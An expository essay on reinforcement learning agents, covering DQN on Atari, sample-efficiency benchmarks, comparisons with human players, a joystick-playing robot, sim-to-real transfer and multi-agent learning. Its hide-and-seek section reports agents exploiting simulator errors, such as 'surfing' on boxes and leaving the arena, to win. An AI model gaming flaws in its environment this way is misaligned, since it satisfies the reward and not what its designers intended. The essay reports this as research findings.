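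An Atari agent is clearly situated, since its actions change what it sees next, but it has at most a very rudimentary simulated body. In many games it steers a small figure, yet it sees the whole screen from outside and feels nothing when the figure falls into a hole.

### How DQN learns

The best-known Atari agent is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which the AI company DeepMind began developing in 2012. It learns to estimate the return of each action. Its neural network calculates this estimate, written Q(s, a) for action a in situation s, from the most recent screens.

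At each step, DQN usually picks the action with the highest Q, but occasionally picks one at random so that it keeps exploring. It then stores what happened (the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation) in a memory called a replay buffer. After every four steps, it draws a random batch of these memories and corrects its estimates. The basic rule for a correction is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

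Here r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action there. The discount factor γ is the same as in the formula for the return. The learning rate η sets the size of the correction.

Suppose an agent is playing Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Its estimate for moving left is 2.0. It moves left and scores 1 point, and its best estimate in the new situation is 3.0. With γ at 0.99, the return now looks like 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, so the old estimate was 1.97 too low. If η is 0.1, the new estimate is 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.97 = 2.197. The next time the agent corrects its estimate for an action that led to the original situation, it will use 2.197 instead of 2.0, so the reward gradually affects the estimates for earlier and earlier actions.

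DQN can't store a separate estimate for every possible screen, so it adjusts the network's weights to shrink the error. This also changes the estimates for similar screens. Learning becomes unstable because each correction can shift the target for the next one. DQN therefore calculates its targets with an older copy of the network, which it replaces from time to time. Drawing memories at random also helps, because consecutive screens are nearly identical and the network would otherwise learn mostly from what had just happened.

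None of this helps if the agent never comes across a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders and jump over a skull to reach the first key, which takes about 70 correct decisions. An agent that explores by occasionally pressing a random button will almost never get there.

### Higher scores from less play

DeepMind trained DQN on 49 games, starting again from scratch for each one, and it reached or passed human level on 29 of them. To compare games, researchers use a human-normalized score, which is 0 for random play and 1 for a professional game tester with about two hours of practice:

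(agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

Averages of human-normalized scores, which set random play at 0 and the human at 1, can mislead. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives reference scores for Boxing of 0.1 points for random play and 12.1 for the human. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists a score of 82 for the agent DreamerV3, which normalizes to 6.8. The same agent's normalized score in Alien is only 0.13. Its average over the two games would be about 3.5, well above the human level, even though it plays Alien far worse than the human. For this reason, researchers also report the median, or the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results.

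DeepMind (2020) announced Agent57, the first agent to beat the human reference score in all 57 games of the standard set. Earlier agents had kept failing at Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing. Agent57 gave itself extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and adjusted how much it explored as it trained. In *Human-level Atari 200x Faster* (2022), Steven Kapturowski and colleagues reported that Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames of practice, or about 40 years of play at normal speed, and that they had reduced this to 390 million frames.

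Other researchers tested how much an agent could learn from about as much play as the human tester had. They were measuring sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The usual test, Atari 100K, allows 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, or just under two hours of play per game. The first agent built for it, SimPLe, averaged a third of the human score. In 2021, EfficientZero averaged nearly twice the human score, with a median slightly above human level. It learned a world model, which predicts what will happen next given what the agent does, and used it to search through possible moves before making one.

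BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster," did about as well in 2023 without planning ahead. It used a much larger network and learned more from each experience. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, explain that DQN updates its network once every four steps, while BBF does best with eight updates per step, 32 times as many. A network updated this often on so few experiences can overfit, learning the details of those experiences instead of how to play. BBF reduces this risk by periodically resetting some of its layers. It also learns to predict how its internal description of the game will change.

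*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names EfficientZero V2, a later version of EfficientZero, as the record holder on Atari 100K. In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues averaged the estimates of five BBF networks. With a lighter training schedule than BBF's best, this raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96 but took about eight times as much computation. Making one network five times as wide instead lowered the mean to 0.72.

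On average, the best agents now learn about as much from two hours of play as the human tester did, but results differ widely between games. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists a mean score of 2.25 for BBF, but human-level scores in only 12 of the 26 games. Atari 100K also leaves out the games that demand the most exploration or memory.

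Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tested agents on ten games that have long been especially hard. Their agent, Wayfarer, teaches itself longer skills, such as crossing a room, and can then choose a whole skill as a single action. It reached a median score of 0.69 after 200 million frames in each game. Neither Wayfarer nor the agents they compared it with scored above zero in Pitfall. Agent57 had beaten the human in that game, but it had far more practice and played many copies of the game at once.

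The human tester is also not a very demanding benchmark. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the top agent by average score gets about 112 times the tester's score, while human world records average 1,230 times the tester's score. When the score for each game is capped so that a few huge scores can't dominate the average, the same agent reaches about 77% of the world records.

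### People and agents playing the same games

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared people with DQN on Frostbite. In this game, the player builds an igloo by jumping on moving ice floes and then has to get inside before freezing. DQN scored less than a tenth as much as the human tester, even though it had practised for 924 hours and the tester for about two. Improved versions of DQN later reached 96% of the human score, but after two hours of play, one of them was barely better than random play. Two of the researchers watched an expert on YouTube for two minutes, and within 20 minutes of practice they were scoring about as well as the tester or better.

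The gap in hours between people and agents is much smaller now that agents can learn many games from two hours of play. Lake and colleagues' other comparison remains more relevant. They imagined asking someone to play Frostbite with a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, touching every ice floe exactly once, or beating a friend by just a little so as not to embarrass them. A person can start on any of these immediately. DQN only estimates how many points it will score, so it would have to be retrained for most of these goals.

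A single paid tester might not be typical of human players. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited 127 people online and had each play one of four Atari games that they had never played before. The researchers told them only which keys to use. People learned to play well in minutes, while the agents of the time needed hundreds of hours. But the players already knew what falling was, and many had surely played other video games.

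Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge matters by altering a game so that players could not rely on it. They made a small game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and opens a door. They then changed how the game looked or responded, without changing the layout, reward or shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each of the main versions.

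| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Rotated, so that things fall sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 |
| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
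| Plain objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 |
| All these visual clues removed | 20 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players got to the key first. Without any visual clues, players wandered almost at random and died about 40 times, and several said they could finish only by memorizing the route. Many gave up, so 20 minutes probably understates how hard it was.

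The changed versions might have been harder to see, so Dubey and colleagues also tested them on a reinforcement learning agent. They used a simpler game because the full one was too hard for the agent. Disguising the objects, hiding them among decoys or disguising the empty space made little difference to how long the agent took. It took nearly twice as long only when platforms no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network has a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking things the same way. This supports the view that people slowed down because they could no longer use what they knew. The evidence is a little weaker because the averages cover only the agent's successful runs.

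It is harder to say where that knowledge came from. Rotating the game and reversing the keys interfere most directly with bodily habits, but each slowed players by only about a minute, while hiding the objects slowed them by about six. Babies expect objects to hold together at two months old, long before they can crawl, so this expectation may come from evolution or from looking. Knowing that keys open doors must come from other people or from the things people make. The experiment is good evidence that people learn games quickly because of what they already know, but it doesn't show that having a body plays a special role.

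Outside knowledge can also hurt. In another small game, a robot stood near a princess, and rewards were hidden elsewhere. People assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### What simple games leave out

A person who learns Frostbite has already spent years handling objects and talking to people. An Atari game offers very little of this experience, but other simulators provide some of what it lacks, so not all simulated environments share the limits of a 1977 console.

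Atari games limit how an agent can manipulate objects far more than simulators with realistic physics do. A child can do almost anything with a cup, including fill it, bang it on the table and wear it as a hat, but the player in Frostbite can't throw a fish at the bear because nobody programmed that action. In a physics simulator, a simulated hand can stack or knock over blocks in ways the programmers never planned. Every simulator still limits manipulation to some extent, because it leaves out effects such as a wet cup slipping or a cracked one breaking unless someone has modeled them.

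Most Atari opponents also follow fixed routines. The bear in Frostbite, for example, can't notice that a player is struggling and show them what to do, as a parent might. Simulators can include other learning agents or people, but researchers usually use Atari games without them.

Language is also nearly absent from Atari games. Their instructions came in printed manuals, which the agents never saw. A simulator could include speech or writing, though. Kiela, Bulat and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Embodiment*, proposed games in which people and artificial agents would have to talk to each other to make plans, and argued that such worlds could become more complex as the agents improved. How much an agent could learn about words there would depend on what there was to talk about. It might learn "wall" by walking into one, but it could not learn "itchy" by feeling an itch.

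The games don't prevent agents from having goals of their own. The emulator would run all of Lake and colleagues' alternative versions of Frostbite. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) gives a similar example from the game Diablo, where a character can leave a trail of ice and some players use it to draw shapes. The usual agent wouldn't do this, because drawing shapes earns no points. Researchers can replace the points with other rewards, and Wayfarer learns its skills from rewards for moving between distant parts of a game, but the designers still choose those rewards. The lack of personal goals therefore comes from how researchers train agents, and moving the same agent to a richer simulator or a robot wouldn't fix it.

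The final gap is that an Atari agent's actions have no effect on later games. It can drive the figure off a ledge repeatedly, and the next game still starts the same way. Simulators don't have to reset, and some online worlds have run for years without doing so. But the people running a simulator can usually restore a saved copy, and a simulated fall causes no physical injury. An agent can learn to avoid lasting harm in a simulator only if someone has programmed lasting harm into it.

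Simple games also limit what researchers can measure. Świechowski and Ślęzak point out that when a game offers only a few sensible moves, it is hard to tell people from programs by watching them play. In rock-paper-scissors, even choosing at random is a good strategy. Equal scores in Breakout are weak evidence that a person and an agent understand the game in the same way.

### Why the agents are narrow

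An agent trained on one Atari game is usually useless at anything else, and may fail even at a slightly different version of that game. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports on trained agents that scored between 31 and 33 in the normal game. When all the cars stood still, which should make crossing easier, one agent's score fell to 7 and two others scored 0. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions an agent learned in and those it is used in.

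An agent could be narrow because its environment is poor, because its learning algorithm is bad, or because it knew nothing when it started. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued along the lines of the first explanation. Kiela and colleagues say something similar when they describe the highest performance an agent can reach as a function of how complex its virtual world is.

Even on the same games, the algorithm makes a big difference to how fast an agent learns. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports that after 10 million frames per game, DQN's average human-normalized score is 0.25 and DreamerV3's is 3.74. However, a better score in the original game doesn't mean that an agent would cope with a changed one. For example, agents can get much better at Freeway without learning to handle a version with parked cars.

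An agent's lack of earlier learning also affects how quickly it learns. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built an agent that starts out knowing that a game consists of objects that interact. It works out the rules for those objects, explores to test them, and plans using what it has found. It learned dozens of simple games about as quickly as people do, and could often handle new levels. This suggests that simple games are rich enough to support fast and flexible learning.

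*Building AIs that learn and think like people*, a newsletter review, objects that the programmers built much of this knowledge in by hand and tuned the agent to their own set of games. It also argues that the approach would not be feasible for real Atari games. This is a serious objection to the agent as a route to general AI. It matters less here, because the question is whether a learner with the right knowledge can get more out of a simple game, and people show that it can.

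The failure is partly due to the environment. In ordinary Freeway the cars always move, so an agent can get a perfect score by relying on patterns in the traffic, without learning that cars are dangerous and empty road is safe. Human players already know the difference from years of crossing roads. An agent trained only on Freeway lacks that experience, and the game does not make up for it.

The best way to test how much the environment contributes to learning is to keep the learning method the same and change only the environments. Oh et al. (2025) at Google DeepMind did something close to this, although they trained a learning rule. Many agents played different games, all using the same rule to update themselves, and the researchers gradually adjusted the rule so that the agents learned better. They trained one version of the rule on 57 Atari games and another on 103 environments, which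 included three-dimensional worlds and games whose levels change each time. The second rule performed better, which suggests that a wider range of environments helps. Results also improved with the total amount of experience, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

The rule learned from Atari alone also worked well in environments that looked nothing like Atari, so a learner can acquire something general even from these simple games when there are many of them and it has to do well across the whole set. *GREMLIN* (2026) reports that learning the rule took about 34 billion steps of experience. DQN could not learn anything similar because its designers gave it one game at a time and erased what it had learned before the next.

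## A robot that plays Atari in real time

Researchers can give an agent more to learn from by training it on a wider range of games, or by making it play the old games with a physical body. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that takes the second approach, which the team built at Keen Technologies, John Carmack's company. The paper's five authors include Carmack, who programmed the games Doom and Quake, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote a leading textbook on reinforcement learning.

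The robot has three motors, two that tilt an ordinary Atari joystick and one that presses its button. A small computer runs the game at 60 frames a second on a five-inch screen, which a camera films. Square markers at the corners of the screen mark where the picture is, and others at the side signal a reward of 1, 0 or −1. A desktop computer reads the camera images, chooses actions and updates the agent's network while the game keeps running. The agent doesn't practice in a simulation of the robot or learn from human demonstrations. The system costs less than $1,000.

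The agent therefore has a physical body, but one that can only work a joystick. The games still run on the same emulator, ALE, so their worlds are no richer than before. This makes the robot a good way to study what physical contact adds by itself.

### Playing a game that does not wait

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, write out the difference between a game that waits for each move, as ALE normally does, and one that keeps going. In the turn-based setting, each step has two parts:

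aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), then sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ)

The agent's policy π picks an action aₜ for the situation sₜ, and the environment's rules p then produce the next situation from both. The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from." In the real-time setting, the two parts happen at once:

sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ) and aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | sₜ, aₜ)

While the agent is looking at sₜ, the game continues under the previous choice, aₜ. The new choice takes effect only in sₜ₊₁, which the agent has not seen yet. To choose well, the agent has to know both sₜ and aₜ, because together they determine sₜ₊₁.

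The robot's delay is much longer than one frame. Javed and colleagues measured the time from a marker appearing on the screen to the joystick reaching the matching position, and it was usually about 165 milliseconds. This is close to a human reaction time, and it doesn't include the time a neural network needs to pick an action. At 60 frames a second, 0.165 × 60 = 9.9, so the game advances about ten frames before a response takes effect. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) gives the standard way to describe such a problem, which is to combine the last situation the agent saw with everything it has done since. For a ten-frame delay, that is:

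xₜ = (sₜ₋₁₀, aₜ₋₁₀, aₜ₋₉, …, aₜ₋₁)

Suppose the robot is playing Pong and the image shows its paddle level with the ball. If its last few commands were "up," the paddle is about to rise and the agent may need to send "down," while the agent may need to send "up" if they were "down." The image is the same in both cases, so an agent that sees only the image can't tell which move is right.

With 18 possible actions on each of ten frames, one image could go with 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion, different action histories. The real robot has far fewer because it chooses a new action only about 15 times a second, so two or three choices are waiting to take effect at any moment. Its network receives a running average of its recent actions along with the image, while DQN receives only the screens. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) supports this design, finding that agents in simulated tasks with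 delays did best when they also received the states and actions from the waiting period.

The robot also acts before it learns. Many agents update their estimates between choosing an action and carrying it out, which does no harm if the game pauses in the meantime. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues, 2018) compared the two orders on a robot arm moving toward an egg. When a person pressed a button, the agent had to stop the arm. If the learning step took at least 50 milliseconds, the agent that learned first failed to stop in time more than four times as often as the one that acted first.

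### Six games and two robots

In their first experiment, Javed and colleagues had the robot learn Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. It did four or five runs of each game, each lasting five and a half hours. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to step in. The agent improved at all six games, with similar results across runs.

This shows that an agent can learn from scratch through a camera and a joystick, with about three times as much play as Atari 100K allows. We can't tell from these results how well the robot plays compared with a person, because Javed and colleagues report the average reward per step. Every reward is 1, 0 or −1, so a dot in Ms. Pac-Man counts as much as a ghost.

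The second experiment tested whether a policy learned on one robot would work on another. The agents trained on each of the six games for six hours. Javed and colleagues then tested each policy on the robot and joystick used in training and on a second set built to the same design. All six policies did worse on the second set, especially in games that need precise timing. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball.

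They then let the agent keep learning in Pong and Kangaroo after the switch, and its performance improved. This improvement is weaker evidence than the drop, because there were only two or three runs per game.

Babies similarly lose their caution about slopes when they change from crawling to walking. In both cases, the learner's knowledge is partly about its own body. The robot's loss is more surprising, because its new body was nearly identical to the old one, and a person who picks up a friend's joystick barely notices the difference. This loss suggests that the agent had learned one robot's timing very exactly and that nothing had required it to learn anything more general.

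The result is good evidence for letting robots keep learning after they leave the lab, but much weaker evidence for the practical claim that a body makes learning more efficient or broader. Practice on the robot taught the agent to cope with a delay and a particular joystick, problems that an agent inside the emulator doesn't have. Nothing in the experiments suggests that having motors helped the agent understand things in the games, such as ghosts or ladders.

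### Worn gears and a reflex

Getting a robot to play for weeks took a lot of repair work. Screws came loose, so the team glued their threads. The plastic gears inside the motors wore down, so they switched to motors with metal gears. Then a plastic part connecting a motor to the arm broke, and they replaced it with a metal one.

Once the robot was sturdy, the joystick began to wear out. This surprised the team, because people use the same joysticks for long periods without trouble. They traced the wear to jerky movement. Each motor's controller pushes harder the further the motor is from its target, and the factory setting for this push was very high. The team lowered it and relied more on a second kind of push, which builds up for as long as the motor is off target. The movements became smooth, but a motor that got stuck would now draw more and more current until it needed a manual restart.

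Javed and colleagues solved this with what they call a reflex. A program constantly checks the current in each motor. If the current goes above 1,200 milliamps, the program holds the motor where it is and cuts its torque for one millisecond. They compare this to the human reflex that protects tendons from too much tension. With the reflex and the smoother movement, one joystick lasted through weeks of continuous use.

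An ordinary Atari simulator has no gears or current, so none of these problems would have come up there. But the agent didn't learn from them. Rough play could damage the robot, so its actions could have lasting effects that Atari games lack, but the reward never accounted for wear on the joystick. The engineers noticed the damage and fixed it, whereas a child who falls over learns more directly from the fall.

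### Carmack's argument and the reply

Carmack had presented an earlier version of the robot in 2025 at Upper Bound, an AI conference in Edmonton. According to the organizer's page for the talk, Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), he argued that AI research is too comfortable in turn-based simulations. In Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), Carmack writes that "Reality is not a turn based game" and raises two problems, speed and delay. Speed is a problem because an agent can act only as often as its network can produce an answer, and some of the agents that learn from the least play are far too slow for a live game.

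According to Carmack, older algorithms cope fairly well with a delay, though as the delay grows they get worse at Breakout sooner than at Ms. Pac-Man. Many newer ones "fall apart" because they learn to predict what follows each action and assume that the action takes effect at once, as in a board game. Programmers can recover much of the lost performance by giving the agent the exact delay, but Carmack considers this "avoiding the problem."

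If Carmack is right, some of the progress on Atari 100K depends on the game waiting for the agent to act. That matters for comparisons with people, since the human tester had to play with human reaction times. It doesn't show that agents need a physical robot, because, as Carmack notes, anyone can add a delay to a simulator with a couple of lines of code. He says it is an open question what other challenges reality poses.

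Ramstedt and Pal prove that any real-time problem of the kind they define is equivalent to a turn-based one in which the situation includes the action already under way. So methods designed for turn-based games can in principle work in real time, though learning may be harder. When they converted simulated tasks to real time in this way, a standard algorithm did worse, and they designed a new one to compensate.

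Simulations can also include the delay caused by thinking. For *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) built a version of Pac-Man in which the ghosts keep moving while the agent plans. Their agent learned when to plan for longer and when to react quickly, and it beat agents that always planned for the same length of time.

Simulating a particular robot is harder. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for an Arcade-Playing Robot*, a developer's project page, describes a robot that learned Pong in simulation and then played it with a real joystick. Delaying each command was not realistic enough, because the simulated joystick could still jump from up to down in a single frame. The developer therefore measured about 1,100 real delays and made the simulated joystick pass through its middle position. Learning took about 3 million steps with no delay, 50 million with a constant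 delay and 500 million with realistic, varying delays. At 30 steps a second, 500 million steps would be more than six months of play. The policy won on the real robot, but by finding a spot where it hardly had to move.

A robot built to play Klask, a tabletop game in which players move magnetic strikers from under the board, gave a similar result. In *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026) first trained it in a simulator with idealized motors, while randomly varying properties such as friction. The resulting policies failed immediately on the real machine. The researchers then recorded the real motors for some minutes, trained a small network to imitate them and added that network to the simulator. Policies trained there worked on the real machine without further practice, though the robot still often missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimeters and won only one of ten games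 against a recreational player. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reports that a four-legged robot also needed a better model of its motors before what it learned in simulation worked on the real robot.

Engineers can therefore simulate delays and motors, at least once someone has measured them. But they can only simulate the problems they know about, and Javed's team didn't expect the joystick to wear out. Problems like this are a good reason to test agents on real machines, though they are weaker evidence that agents have to learn there.

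### What would decide between them

Javed and colleagues suggest training agents in simulation for hundreds of millions of frames and then testing them on the robot. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with Breakout in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*. Their agent watches a screen through a camera and sends key presses through a circuit board, so it has no moving parts. They trained three DQN agents for 10 million steps each: one in the ordinary simulator, one with the camera and a game that waited for each move, and one with the camera, the circuit board and a game that didn't wait. The scores below are human-normalized, with human level at 1.

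| Where the agent learned | Training time (days) | Score where it learned | Score with camera, game waits | Score with camera, real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.3 | 11.6 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| Camera, game waits | 8.2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | not tested |
| Camera, real time | 19.1 | 0.49 | not tested | 0.49 |

The camera alone made the agent from the simulator drop from far above human level to almost random play, even without any delay. The camera's picture was slightly blurred, distorted and dim, which would hardly bother a person.

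This is strong evidence against training an agent in a clean simulator and expecting it to work on a real robot. It doesn't refute the reply to Carmack, because Zhou and colleagues used a simulator with perfect images and no delay. A fairer test would add a simulator that reproduces the blur, delays and joystick movements measured on a real robot. Researchers would train one agent there and another on the robot, using the same learning method, and then test both on a second robot that neither had used. They would need to compare the agents after equal amounts of practice, and again after giving the simulator-trained agent as much practice as it could get in the time the other spent training on the robot.

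If the simulated agent did as well, physical contact would have added nothing that couldn't be learned from measurements. If it kept falling behind even as the simulator improved, Carmack's case would be much stronger. To test whether a body makes learning broader, both agents should also learn a new game. An agent that had learned only to handle a joystick should learn the controls faster, but it would still have to learn how the ghosts behave.

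## Agents that learn among other agents

The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man follow the same rules however well the player does, so an agent that can reliably avoid them has nothing more to learn from them. If the ghosts could learn too, they would get better at catching the agent, and the agent would have to find new ways to escape. It could keep facing new problems without anyone changing the game's rules.

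### Why other learners change an environment

Reinforcement learning usually treats the rules of the environment as fixed. If another agent acts at the same time, though, what happens next depends on its action as well. Write a for the first agent's action, b for the second agent's, and π₂ for the second agent's policy. The chance that the first agent ends up in situation s′ is then an average over everything the second agent might do:

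p₁(s′ | s, a) = Σ π₂(b | s) × p(s′ | s, a, b), summed over all actions b

Here p stands for the rules of the game, which never change. But π₂ changes as the second agent learns, which changes p₁, so the first agent in effect faces a new environment.

Suppose a hider chooses between two rooms and a seeker can search only one. If the hider goes left 80% of the time, a seeker that always searches the left room wins 80% of the time. The hider then learns to go left only 20% of the time. The seeker's old habit now wins only 20% of the time, although the rooms haven't changed. The players soon have nothing more to learn from this game, because once both choose at random, neither can do better by changing.

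In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) use "autocurriculum" to mean a sequence of challenges that agents create for one another by adapting. They start with a solitaire game in which a player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places white stones and competes for the same territory, turns the game into Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

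Leibo and colleagues present autocurricula as a possible answer to the "problem problem." Researchers who want more capable agents have to keep designing new environments, which is slow, but agents that adapt to each other produce new problems for one another. Autocurricula may also help with exploration. An agent normally has to give up some reward to try unfamiliar actions. Among other learners, it can pursue the highest reward it knows of and still try new things, because the others keep making its old methods fail.

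Solving a problem through cooperation can also create a new one. If people who share a fishery catch too many fish, they can agree to punish anyone who takes too much. But then someone has to monitor the catches, and everyone would rather leave that to somebody else.

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that a system has to generate new data to go beyond what people already know. They point out that a system trained on everything known before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted its result. A reinforcement learning agent generates new data by acting, but in a small, unchanging world it settles into repeating the same actions and stops learning. Other agents can keep disrupting this routine by competing or cooperating with the agent, or by giving it something to copy.

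The double-slit example supports only part of this argument. It shows that a learner sometimes has to run an experiment, but one physicist could do that alone. The case for learning among others rests more on human history, in which people have built on each other's discoveries for many generations. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call this compounding innovation and acknowledge that no multi-agent system has achieved it yet.

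Autocurricula can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock teaches the opponent to choose paper, which makes scissors the best reply, and then rock again. Agents that forget old strategies can become vulnerable to them again, so developers often have agents practice against earlier versions of themselves. Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans escaped such cycles because their cultures preserved what earlier generations learned. This is plausible, but it implies that competition alone may not be enough to escape them. Ngo also discusses training agents together, as part of the dispute over AI risk.

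### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) tested how much simple agents could learn by competing with each other. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, one to three hiders played hide-and-seek against one to three seekers in a physics simulator. The arena had random walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Each agent had a very simple body, a sphere that could move, turn, grab a nearby object and lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

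A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody earned any reward. At each later step, the hiders received −1 if a seeker could see any of them and 1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. An agent that left the play area lost 10. The agents learned to use boxes and ramps, although they were not rewarded directly for doing so.

| Strategy | Team that learned it | Games played by then |
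|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building forts out of boxes and walls | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using ramps to get over the walls of a fort | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Moving the ramps far away and locking them | Hiders | About 110 million |
| "Surfing" on a box to the fort | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building a fort | Hiders | Later still |

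To surf, a seeker pushed a box up to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp onto the box, grabbed the box and rode it to the fort. This worked because of a quirk in the simulator that let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the floor, and a box they were holding moved with them. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had not expected this.

Agents found other loopholes, such as leaving the arena while shielded by boxes. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, the researchers expected them to build a big fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move, then walled them in. Trapping the seekers was a clever solution within the rules, but surfing would be useless to a real robot. Competition made the agents search their environment so thoroughly that they also found errors in the simulation.

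The agents also needed a lot of experience to learn by competing. At 240 steps a game, 380 million games come to about 91 billion steps, more than the nearly 80 billion frames that Agent57 needed for Atari. The strategies depended on the environment as well as the opponents. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, the agents developed only two or four of the six strategies, depending on how much else varied. When they also fixed the starting positions, the agents developed only two.

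These agents only loosely resemble a society. They all used the same network, though each acted on its own observations, and none had a teacher. Agents with separate networks went through the same six stages but needed more experience. Teamwork helped, since hiders in teams of three locked 36% more boxes during the preparation phase than hiders playing alone. But interaction helped here mainly by giving each agent an opponent that improved as it did.

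The researchers tested whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned anything general by giving them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with new agents and with agents that had been rewarded in training for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: returning to a starting point after locking a box, finding out the order in which to lock four boxes, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents rewarded for novelty at keeping track of boxes that moved out of sight.

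The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek agents had built forts in millions of games, but they learned this task slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch. On tasks that involved moving objects, agents taken from the first stage of training, before any had used a tool, did about as well as those from later stages.

OpenAI concluded that the agents could move objects precisely in hide-and-seek but couldn't use that skill elsewhere after only a little practice. Their memory improved during training, so they gained something beyond the game. Still, the results suggest that an agent can learn an impressive series of strategies and remain almost as narrow as one trained on Atari games.

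### Learning from a demonstrator

Hide-and-seek has no experts for a beginner to copy. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind wanted an agent that could learn from another player within minutes, as a visitor learns a route by following a guide. In their paper, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, cultural transmission means passing knowledge from one individual to another.

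Their agent moved around a simulated landscape with hills, obstacles and colored spheres. It earned a point for each sphere it visited in the right order and lost a point for each mistake, but it had to discover the order. The order was a cycle that the agent could follow in either direction. With n spheres, the chance of guessing a correct order is 2 ÷ (n − 1)!, or one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five.

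A second player, a simple program that knew the order, made the rounds as well. The agent could see this expert but got no reward for following it. During training, the expert disappeared and came back at random. The researchers measured how much the agent had learned from the expert like this:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) ÷ E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) ÷ E

CT stands for cultural transmission, and E is the expert's score. The agent's score is A_solo when it plays alone, A_full when the expert stays throughout, and A_half when the expert leaves halfway. Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent scores 0 alone. If the agent can only follow the expert, it scores 20 when the expert stays and 10 when the expert leaves halfway, so CT is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. If it also remembers the order, it scores 20 both times and CT is 1.

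In a small world with four spheres, the agent first wandered, then learned to follow the expert, and later learned to continue after the expert had left. Finally, CT fell back toward zero while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to work out the order by trying different spheres and no longer needed help. It beat the expert, which always went through the middle of each sphere when touching the edge was enough.

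An agent trained without an expert never reached that stage. It received so many penalties for wrong guesses that it learned to avoid the spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues also tried removing other parts of the training.

| What the researchers removed | Result |
|---|---|
| The expert | The agent avoids the spheres and scores nothing |
| The agent's memory | It scores nothing |
| Practice at predicting where the expert is | It ignores the expert and scores nothing |
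| The expert's absences | It follows well but can't continue alone |
| A gradual increase in difficulty | It does much worse in complex worlds |

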